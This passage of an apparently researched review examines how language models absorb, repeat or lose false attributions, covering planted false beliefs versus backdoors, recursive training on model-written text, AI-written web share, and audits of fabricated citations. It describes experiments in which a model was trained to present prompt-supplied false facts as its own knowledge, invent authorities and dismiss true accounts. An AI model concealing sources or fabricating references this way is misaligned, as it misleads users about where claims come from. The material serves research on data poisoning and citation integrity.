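However, those documents implanted backdoors, which differ from mistaken beliefs. A backdoor makes a model respond in a particular way to a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a larger corpus doesn't train the model to respond to it differently. A mistaken belief about surgery has to affect the answers to many different questions, and a larger corpus also contains more true text about surgery. The number of documents needed to implant a belief could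 therefore grow with the corpus, even if the number needed for a backdoor does not.

The title of a fabricated reference is nearly unique, so a model may need relatively few copies to learn that "Circadian Debt in" continues with "Surgical Teams". But a student who wants evidence about tired surgeons won't type those words, so to cite the invented paper, the model would have to favour it over all the real ones on the subject. Asking models to complete known fabricated titles would therefore overstate how often they would offer those titles to the student.

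### When training documents disagree

A corpus can contain both a false attribution and the correct one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied such conflicts in small models that trained on maths problems, each of which appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the right answer with that of all the wrong answers that could have occurred:

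share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When they all followed one false rule, it scored 49%, so it did not favor correct answers. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although they still slightly favored correct answers over those from one false rule that corrupted only the first step of a calculation.

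When the false answers followed a consistent rule, the model usually ranked the more common answer higher. It ranked the false answer higher in 72% of comparisons when false answers outnumbered correct ones by three to two, and in 90% when the ratio was four to one.

Models that generate references rarely invent the same one twice, so their fabrications start out as scattered errors. Copying can turn one of them into a consistent error. If most texts that give a source for a claim name the same invented paper, Krestnikov's results give no reason to expect training to favour the real source. Even the modest advantage that true answers have over scattered errors may not apply to references, because a model can't work out who first reported a finding the way it can work out the answer to a maths problem.

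The order of the documents can also matter, since a model gradually forgets what it doesn't see again. When Tian and Rizoiu followed the false capitals with training on the true ones, models went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Just leaving the false statements out of later training did not have this effect, and in one test the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Chang and colleagues found that models forget new facts they have seen only a few times, but a model may not forget an error it has learned thoroughly.

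The correction was also shallower than those direct comparisons suggest. In an experiment where false capitals had replaced the true ones, the corrected models chose the right capital in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same correction without the earlier false training did so in 88.4%. The experiment covered one model and three runs. The damage was much smaller when false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is more likely in a real corpus.

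Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether models learn more from authoritative sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that models absorbed new statements slightly more readily if the statements carried a marker that had earlier accompanied reliable ones. The effect was larger in bigger models. But when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, or to remove all such names, the models' belief in the false facts did not change.

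Writing style may matter more. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened models' belief on some of Slocum's tests. Krestnikov also cites *Formality is Favored* (2024) as finding that models favor more formal, polished text when their training texts conflict. If so, models may favor a fabricated reference in a research paper over a correct attribution in a blog post, but not over a correct attribution in another paper.

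A search tool can also give a model documents that conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favored sources with more credible reputations, even when the models could abstain. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), which gave models contradictory sources, found none that consistently followed the reliable one. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often followed the last.

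### Comparing models with human source memory

Language models tend to name plausible sources, as people do when they have forgotten where they read something. Some of these experiments suggest further similarities.

In the bushfire study, models reproduced the story more reliably than its details. Of the 15 answers that claimed arson arrests, only seven gave the figure of 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described "arrests for arson", and 58.3% of the answers still made the false claim. They compare this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of a message for longer than its exact details. The comparison seems fair, although the detail the models lost was a number rather than a source.

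Plausibility also affects which claims a model accepts and which sources it names. The more probable a model found a false fact before training, the more fully it accepted that fact afterward, and this accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most of Slocum's measures. The evidence about sources comes from other tests, in which models assembled references from surnames and title words that suited the topic.

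Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closest to showing a model keep a claim and drop its source. They put a false fact in a marked part of the prompt. Before their training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, almost always named the prompt as the source when it used such a fact. They then trained it on documents about thousands of other false facts, placing each document after a prompt that contained the relevant fact. Afterwards, the model often presented new false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge. In one example, it also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated.

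People made a similar mistake when they claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own, but the model's mistake had a different cause. The false fact was still in the prompt, so the source was still available to the model. Training had taught it to leave the source out, and in a further stage Sutradhar and Roger explicitly rewarded it for doing so. It was more likely to credit the prompt for events after its knowledge cutoff, since it had no earlier information about them. People may reason similarly when they conclude that they must have heard something from someone else because they couldn't have known it themselves.

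Source monitoring also includes telling real things from imagined ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could tell names of real things from names of fictional ones, including invented names the models had never seen. Training on many documents about a single false fact weakened this ability, while training on thousands of different facts, each supplied in the prompt, left it mostly intact. Training on many documents that repeat one false claim might therefore make a model more likely to treat an invented researcher as real, although the test didn't include references.

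A warning can make people doubt a false headline, though the doubt can fade within two weeks. But the warnings on Slocum's documents did little to keep models from treating plausible facts as true in the first place.

The comparison with human memory fails most seriously because a model has no memory of learning a fact. People work out where a memory came from using clues from the event itself, though these can mislead. A model answering without retrieval has no comparable clues, so when someone asks where it learned a fact, it generates an answer as it would any other reference.

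Training leaves some trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. Probes could tell the first set from the last with about 90% accuracy, and after extra training the model could report which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy. After 30 more rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. A set also looked more recent if the model had trained on it for longer. This trace is a little like the familiarity people get from repetition, and neither reveals who reported a fact.

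## What happens when models repeatedly train on or retrieve model-written text

Experiments with planted falsehoods cover a single round of training. In recursive training, each model trains partly on text the previous one wrote. Most simulations of this loop test whether models get worse over time, and the answer depends largely on what happens to the human-written text in the training data.

### Replacing human text or keeping it

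In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues analysed chains in which each model trains only on the output of the one before. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026), they proved that for some simple statistical models such a chain always ends in collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied chains in which each model trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models produced, and showed that for linear models such a chain need not end in collapse.

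A very simple model shows why the outcomes differ. Suppose a model only has to learn an average, which it estimates from m examples with standard deviation σ. Its expected squared error is σ²/m. If the second model sees only m examples generated by the first, it inherits the first model's error and adds one of its own, and so does every later model. After t models, the expected squared error is

t · σ²/m

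and it keeps growing. If each new batch joins the old ones instead, the t-th batch makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for only 1/t as much. The expected squared error is then

(σ²/m) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so even after a thousand models the expected error is at most 64% larger than the first model's. Keeping the old data limits how much the error grows, but it adds no new information that could correct the first model's mistakes.

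The web differs somewhat from both chains. Old pages and archives survive, so later text doesn't simply replace earlier text, and people keep writing new pages.

### A rare attribution over ten rounds

An average can stay accurate while rare facts disappear, and many correct attributions are rare.

> In an invented example, 1,000 sentences name a source for the finding that nurses respond more slowly after four night shifts in a row. Two credit Okafor-Lund, who reported it, and the other 998 credit a famous sleep researcher.

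Suppose a model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. Each sentence has a 0.2% chance of crediting Okafor-Lund, so on average two will. But there is a 14% chance (0.998^1000) that none will, and then the next model cannot learn the correct name. If the loop runs for long enough, only one name will remain. Each name's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so Okafor-Lund disappears in 99.8% of cases.

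The table gives the chance that no correct credit is left in the newest training text. The figures are calculated from this invented example, assuming each sentence is an independent draw.

| What each new model trains on | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new model-written sentences | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 900 new model-written sentences and 100 new human ones, 0.2% of which are correct | 14% | 39% | 43% |
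| The same mixture, but 5% of the human sentences are correct | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| All earlier sentences plus 1,000 new model-written ones | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the correct name often disappears, but never permanently, because there is an 18% chance each round that a human writer mentions it again. In the third row, some writers have looked up the paper, and the average share of correct credits rises from 0.2% to 3.3% after ten rounds, moving towards the 5% rate in the human sentences. In the last row, the two original sentences stay in the corpus, but a model might still produce the correct name only rarely.

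The number of copies matters more than their share. If 200 out of 100,000 sentences credited Okafor-Lund, the share would still be 0.2%, but the chance of losing all 200 within ten rounds would be practically zero. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) likewise conclude in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that simple models trained on many samples take a long time to forget.

So far the famous researcher's only advantage is a larger starting share, but real systems can add another. As Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *FORTIFAI*, common methods of generating text favour likely wording, so the output over-represents whatever was already common. One such method is lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely choices. At a temperature of 0.7, if the name counts as a single choice, Okafor-Lund's share falls from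 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7,000, and the chance of losing the name in the first round rises from 14% to 87%.

### What fresh human text can repair

Wang, Niu and Li studied what they call contaminated recursive training, the case closest to the web, where people and models both keep adding text. Each round adds a batch of new human text and new output from the latest model to everything collected so far, and the next model trains on the whole collection. The human share of each new batch is α.

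Their proof needs two assumptions. The first is that a model trained only on n samples of real data would have an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p), for some positive p. The second concerns how they measure error: a mixture of several distributions can't be further from the truth than the weighted average of its parts. Many standard measures meet this condition. Under these assumptions, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as

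t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. So the models keep improving as long as some of the new text in every round is human, although they may improve very slowly. With p = 0.5 and at least 60% human text, the guaranteed error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. With 10% human text, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. These are upper limits on the error, so real models could do better.

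However, the models converge on the human text, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues show that if human writers keep making the same errors at the same rate, the models approach that flawed distribution as fast as they would otherwise approach the true one. In the invented example, if 95% of new human sentences credited the famous researcher, the models would end up doing so 95% of the time. If people gradually correct their errors, so that the bias shrinks as t^(−q), the models approach the truth at a rate set by the smallest of p, q and α.

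The main weakness of fresh human text as a remedy for false attributions is that it contains them too. Quotation errors were common in medical papers before chatbots existed, and new papers repeat old errors. The theory also assumes that the human text doesn't depend on model output. An author who copies a fabricated reference from a chatbot breaks that assumption, because the paper looks like fresh human evidence but contains a model's error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people select and edit model output before publishing it, and that much new text can't be classed as purely human or purely synthetic. They also note that the theory doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, a measure that developers commonly use to train language models.

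They tested the idea on a GPT model with 125 million parameters, training it for 50 rounds on about a million tokens per round. With no human text, the variety of the model's output fell nearly to zero. With 10% human text, the output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting Wikipedia passages it had not trained on. They did not check whether the model's output was true.

Other researchers have reported worse results. Wang and colleagues describe one study in which performance declined as synthetic data accumulated alongside a fixed set of human data, and another in which returning a small part of the original data each round only delayed collapse. Neither study added new human data, which may explain much of the difference. Shabgahi and colleagues cite work in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse. But researchers define collapse in several ways, from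 a complete breakdown to a modest loss compared with training on human text alone, so these findings don't necessarily contradict one another.

### How much of the web models have written

When models repeatedly train on or retrieve text, the effect depends on what share of the incoming text is model-written. For new English-language web pages, the best estimates of that share are about a third.

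In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025, it classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in the team's own tests, but these used only 20 human and 20 AI texts per length range.

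Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also reported 35%, for pages in a July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, and they may not be typical. Pew used an open version of Pangram, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The open and commercial versions agreed on 96% of pages, but this overstates their consistency because most pages are human-written and two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

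Estimates for the whole web, including old pages, differ much more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They combined two detectors and used crawls from before 2022 to estimate how often each one wrongly flags human text. The correction makes a large difference, because the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual pages in those early crawls.

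| Text | Share with signs of AI writing or editing | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| New English-language websites, mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| All English-language pages, July 2026 | about 10% | Pew Research Center |
| All pages, August 2026 | about 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |

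The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports a 10% share, less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the same archive and language. Part of the gap exists because Visokay's group excluded pages with little text, which left 58% of the archive, and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. In their tests, the open Pangram model caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text. If Pew's 10% included no short pages and its detector caught AI text at the same rate, the comparable figure would be 0.10 / (0.58 × 0.73), or about 24%. That is still well below 32.8%, so the share of AI text on the whole web remains uncertain.

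If about a third of new text comes from models, α would be around 0.65. Under Wang's theory, that is high enough not to slow improvement when p is 0.5. But these estimates count a page as AI text even if its author only used a chatbot to polish the prose, and they don't show who chose the sources. A filtered training corpus can also have a different mixture, because the share of AI text is about 6% on both .edu and .gov sites but 29.5% on .com sites.

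More AI text has not clearly made the web less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues asked fact-checkers to test claims from their sample, and months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false claims (a correlation of −0.19, which chance could easily produce). The comparison covered 33 months and used 50 fact-checkers recruited online. They checked claims but not references, so an accurate statement with an invented source could have passed.

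### How fast models change in experiments

Some dramatic collapses may be due more to software than to recursive training itself. Text-generating programs use random numbers to choose among likely words, and a "seed" fixes those numbers so that users can repeat a run. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that vLLM, a program for running language models, gave every request in a batch the same random numbers when the user set a single seed for the batch. If the next round used the same seed, the same words were favored again, and each round of training made them more likely.

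In one model with 1.6 billion parameters, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. When Liu and Han changed the seed each round, the share fell only to 0.95, and when they gave every request its own seed, it hardly changed. They found signs of the same problem in the data from one published study of model collapse, but their results don't show that it explains earlier collapses in general.

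Recursive training still caused harm after the fault was removed. Of eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three rounds. The incoherent models still scored well on variety because nonsense text contains little repetition. *SIGMA* (2026) also reports slow change, with a mild but steady narrowing over 50 rounds even though each round restarted from the same base model.

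A short period of self-training can even improve a model. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model got better at reasoning, maths and code after training on text it had generated without any prompt. A small Llama model improved only on some comprehension tests. In a separate experiment with Pythia models, word-for-word recall of training text fell by more than 95% while scores on ordinary tests held steady or rose. A model needs nearly exact recall to reproduce a reference, so it might lose references while seeming as capable as before, though the experiment didn't test this.

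### Facts and biases across generations

To tell whether a model has retained its facts, researchers need to measure them separately from its fluency. The usual measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model can predict the style of a Wikipedia article well without knowing the facts in it. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier work has found a "fluency-versus-facts divergence" in language models under recursive training.

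To test factual knowledge directly, Shabgahi and colleagues wrote questions about the training text, each with a true and a false continuation, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. They ran six stages with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At each stage the model rewrote all the earlier text and received one new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. These conditions are harsher than those on the web, where the original pages survive beside the rewritten ones. The team also trained models to ignore any token they already predicted with high confidence, since such tokens are often a sign of the model's own writing. After six stages, these models answered more of the factual questions correctly than models trained normally.

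The most detailed measurements concern gender bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. For each profession, they compared how often the model recognised it from men's biographies and from women's, then combined the 28 differences into one gap in percentage points.

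They generated text by having the model either continue the first 30 tokens of a human biography or write a whole biography after seeing three human examples. They also compared continuing to train the same model each round with starting each round from an earlier version. The table gives the gap and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning on which guessing scores about 25%.

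| Training text | Gender gap, start to end | MMLU score, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 to 12.6 | 42.1% to 34.6% |
| Continued biographies, model carried forward | 13.2 to 19.4 | 42.1% to 32.1% |
| Whole biographies, model carried forward | 13.2 to 13.5, with a peak of 18.8 | 42.1% to 24.6% |
| Continued biographies, fresh start each round | 13.2 to 17.9 | 42.1% to 39.1% |
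| Whole biographies, fresh start each round | 13.2 to 18.9 | 42.1% to 37.3% |

The gap widened with synthetic text in every setting, though in one it later shrank again. With human text it stayed between 11 and 13 points. The largest changes often followed existing stereotypes. When the model continued biographies and carried its training forward, the gap between its recognition of female and male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women. Among interior designers, however, the gap in favour of women narrowed from 30 to 21 points.

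Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general performance falls, and emphasise that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same five rounds. This is weak evidence of fluency, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. The human-only model also lost 7.5 points on MMLU, so much of the decline came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The model that wrote whole biographies and kept its training from one round to the next showed the clearest extra loss of knowledge. Its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, even though its perplexity also improved.

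None of these experiments measured attributions. The closest they come is an example in which Proskurina's models continued a dietitian's biography. In the human-written original, she has a master's degree from Stony Brook University. Over five rounds, the models instead named Brigham Young, Utah State, Ohio State, the University of Texas at Houston and a "College of Southern California". The first model also credited two books to a "Dr. Rittenhouse", a name absent from the original. Each model made up a new false detail rather than repeating an earlier one, as models usually do when they invent references.

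These results tentatively suggest that recursive training should weaken rare but correct links between claims and sources first, because few copies of them exist. It may strengthen common associations, such as that between a subject and its best-known author, much as it strengthened the link between nurses and women. But roughly a thousand biographies per profession supported the link between nurses and women, and most references have far less support. A single fabricated reference is also rare, so recursive training alone is more likely to lose it than to spread it. It probably spreads only if people or search tools copy it.

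### When model-written pages enter a search index

Models with search tools can reuse model-written text without any retraining. A model answers a question from the pages it finds, someone publishes the answer, and a later search on the same question can retrieve the new page. *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) studies this kind of loop in a network of models, using a searchable database to represent the web.

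How such a loop affects the spread of an error depends on how the tool uses the pages it retrieves. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the pages in a large index credit a finding to the wrong person. A tool that fetches one page at random and repeats its attribution will be wrong 10% of the time, so publishing its answers leaves the share of wrong pages unchanged on average. A tool that fetches three pages and follows the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, so publishing its answers reduces that share. Following the majority has this effect whenever fewer than half of the pages are wrong. If more than half are wrong, it makes the error more common. At 60%, for example, the tool will be wrong 65% of the time.

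A preference for model-written pages would shift that point. If models wrote 30% of the pages, and only those pages had the wrong source, the three-page tool would be wrong 22% of the time. If it were three times as likely to fetch any given model-written page as any given human-written one, it would be wrong 59% of the time, even though most pages were right. Researchers disagree about whether retrieval systems have such a preference.

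Search engines that give weight to links should, however, tend to rank human-written pages higher, because AI text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, compared with 11.6% from the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The ranking helps most with popular subjects, which have well-linked pages. On a narrow question, such as who first measured the reaction times of nurses after four night shifts, a little-known page may be the only one that gives an answer.

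## How many false attributions audits find in published text and AI answers

The number of false attributions already in print matters because later models can repeat them. Auditors have mostly counted fabricated references, because they can look up a title without judging what the paper says. Even this check can go wrong, because catalogues miss real works, software garbles titles when it reads PDFs, and authors shorten or misspell titles.

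*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) revises an audit whose first version reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved. İlter rechecked the same papers, reading the reference lists from their source files instead of from PDFs and searching by hand for the works that software had failed to find. Only 13 of the 9,012 references (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated.

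None of the 939 references that the first version had called phantoms was among the 13 that were actually fabricated. One fault was that the software had added extra characters to the ends of valid identifiers. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. The corrected figure is still rough, because 11 of the 13 came from just two papers, and a different sample of 50 papers could easily have included several like those two or none.

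### Measuring the excess over an old error rate

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them published between 2020 and 2025. They compared the share of references they couldn't find before and after chatbots became common, so they didn't have to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated.

They first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and a second search with cleaned-up titles left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

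Some references still had no match, as did some in papers written before ChatGPT. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as the ordinary rate of catalogue gaps and software errors, and count only the excess as fabrication. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now, they would estimate that 0.4% are fabricated.

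The method assumes that ordinary failures to match real works have stayed at their old rate. If authors had started citing more obscure material after 2022, the estimate would count some real works as non-existent. But the excess is larger in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more such signs. A general change in citing habits wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The method can also undercount, because it looks only for non-existent titles and accepts small differences in wording.

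The table gives the estimates for August 2025. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN host preprints, which authors post before or without peer review. PubMed Central (PMC) holds mainly peer-reviewed biomedical articles. Zhao's group sampled 10% of its recent papers.

| Collection | References checked | Estimated share fabricated | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
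| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (biomedicine) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The best-known number from this audit, 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, is based on the assumption that the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PMC, and the PMC count was apparently scaled up from the sample. Neither extrapolation looks unreasonable.

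The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although AI-assisted writing had already spread quickly in early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile references automatically. Publication delays could explain part of the lag in journals, but little of it on preprint servers.

### Who publishes them, and who gets the credit

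The false references are spread across many papers rather than coming from a few careless authors who invented entire reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers apparently have one or two false references among dozens of real ones, which makes the false ones difficult for a reviewer to notice.

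Papers with fabricated references tended to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors in a comparison group of similar papers, and in PMC 27% fewer. Small teams had higher rates of fabricated references than large ones. By 2025 these authors were publishing much more than before and had largely caught up with the comparison group.

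The names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher's profile, so many of the supposed authors don't exist either. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. This fits the experiments in which models favoured prominent papers.

The real references in the same papers also leaned towards productive and much-cited authors. Zhao and colleagues think this could redistribute more credit than the fabrications do, because papers contain far more real references. This is plausible, but they can't tell which of the real references came from a model, and inexperienced authors might cite famous researchers more often anyway.

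### What moderators and journals catch

Screening stops some fabricated references, mostly by rejecting the papers that contain them. Zhao's group obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators still let through an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references. They don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected those manuscripts for other faults.

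Peer review didn't remove many fabricated references either. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and report that 85.3% of the fabrications remained in the published versions. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works that the catalogues lack, and editors had no reason to delete those.

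*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), an investigation by *Nature*'s news team, cites Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. Shockman estimates that the software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. One journal editor told the news team of rejecting a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

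Both findings can be true because Zhao's group followed only preprints that a journal eventually published, so rejected papers dropped out of the comparison. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts and still leave the false references in the ones they accept. A journal's prestige offers limited protection. The rate in PMC was clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

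### Two audits of biomedical papers that disagree

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz's group published an audit in *The Lancet* of the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because many authors take their references from reviews. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabrications. In the worst case described, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, and all 18 were credited to real urologists.

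This audit's results appear to differ greatly from Zhao's. Topaz's total works out at one fabricated reference in 24,000. Zhao's estimate for PMC in August 2025 is one in 370, 65 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from the dates covered. Topaz's total includes 2023, when fabrications were still rare. At the end of 2025, the team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is one fabricated reference in every 7,700, so the gap narrows to a factor of about 20.

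The choice of references probably explains most of the rest. HealthDay (2026) reports that Topaz's team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each article it lists. That excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if a person or program had attached a real paper's identifier to it.

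A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so publishers or PMC probably add them afterwards with matching software, which sometimes picks the wrong paper. If so, Topaz's team mainly counted fabricated references that the software had wrongly matched to real papers, and excluded those it had correctly left unmatched.

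By a rough calculation, both audits could be right. Papers in the Topaz audit had about 51 references each, of which about 11.5 had no identifier. At Zhao's rate of 0.27%, 10,000 such papers would contain about 1,370 fabricated references. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers. If the rest all lacked identifiers, about 1.1% of references without identifiers would be fabricated. That seems quite possible, since fabricated references ought to be more common in that group.

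Topaz's team also preferred missing a fabrication to making a false accusation. They used several filters to remove formatting differences, then searched four databases before calling a reference fabricated. In their own test on 500 records, 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate what share of all fabrications they had caught. Ella Flemyng, of the medical-review organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the short published letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

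Naddaf and Quill's investigation also suggests the *Lancet* figures are too low. With Grounded AI, they screened more than 4,000 randomly chosen 2025 publications from five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. Another 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear.

That is about one publication in 62, around seven times Topaz's rate for the same year. The samples differ, because *Nature*'s covered all subjects and included books and conference papers. But the *Nature* team's count is probably low too, because they checked only 100 publications by hand and a few hundred others had shown some risk. At one in 62, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly works published in 2025 would have an invalid reference.

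For biomedicine, Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the actual number of fabricated references, while Topaz's is better evidence of the trend. Topaz's filters probably missed most fabrications in every year, but if they missed a similar share each year, the tenfold rise in affected papers is real. Changes in how PMC matches references could have altered that share.

### Computer science conferences

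Audits of computer science conferences have been smaller, so people could check the suspicious references by hand. *GhostCite* covers 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530, and a team of 16 spent about a month checking them. They judged 739 invalid. They couldn't trace 603 of these, and the other 136 were mangled references to real works.

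Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. More than half of the 2025 rate could therefore have come from the kinds of error that already existed before 2025. One reference the team couldn't trace, "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", appeared in a security paper in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The team checked the complete proceedings it was supposed to be in and didn't find it.

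Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a sharper rise at three conferences on language processing, from 20 papers with false references in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but when they checked these by hand, only 295 had a false reference. When a paper had just one flagged reference, it was usually a false alarm, but all ten papers with nine or more flagged references had at least one false reference.

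Estimates differ widely even for one conference. GPTZero, which makes AI detectors, scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and identified 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate in *Phantom References* that roughly one NeurIPS 2025 paper in twenty has at least two fabricated references. They also count references to real works with substantially wrong author lists, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

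| Audit | Papers | False references counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | Eight AI and security conferences | Untraceable works; real works with a badly wrong title or other details | 0.89% a year in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | Untraceable works; real works with at least two key details wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
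| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | References that staff judged probably fabricated | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Non-existent works; substantially wrong author lists | About 5% with two or more |

Most audits give too little attention to references with wrong authors, which credit real work to people who didn't do it. *Testing Our Foundations* identified 30 fabricated references in computing-education papers. Thirteen cited works that don't exist, and the other 17 gave real titles with at least some invented authors.

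One of the 17 cites a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with the correct conference and identifier, but credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent scholars who did not write it. A reviewer would probably recognise the names and the title, and the link would work.

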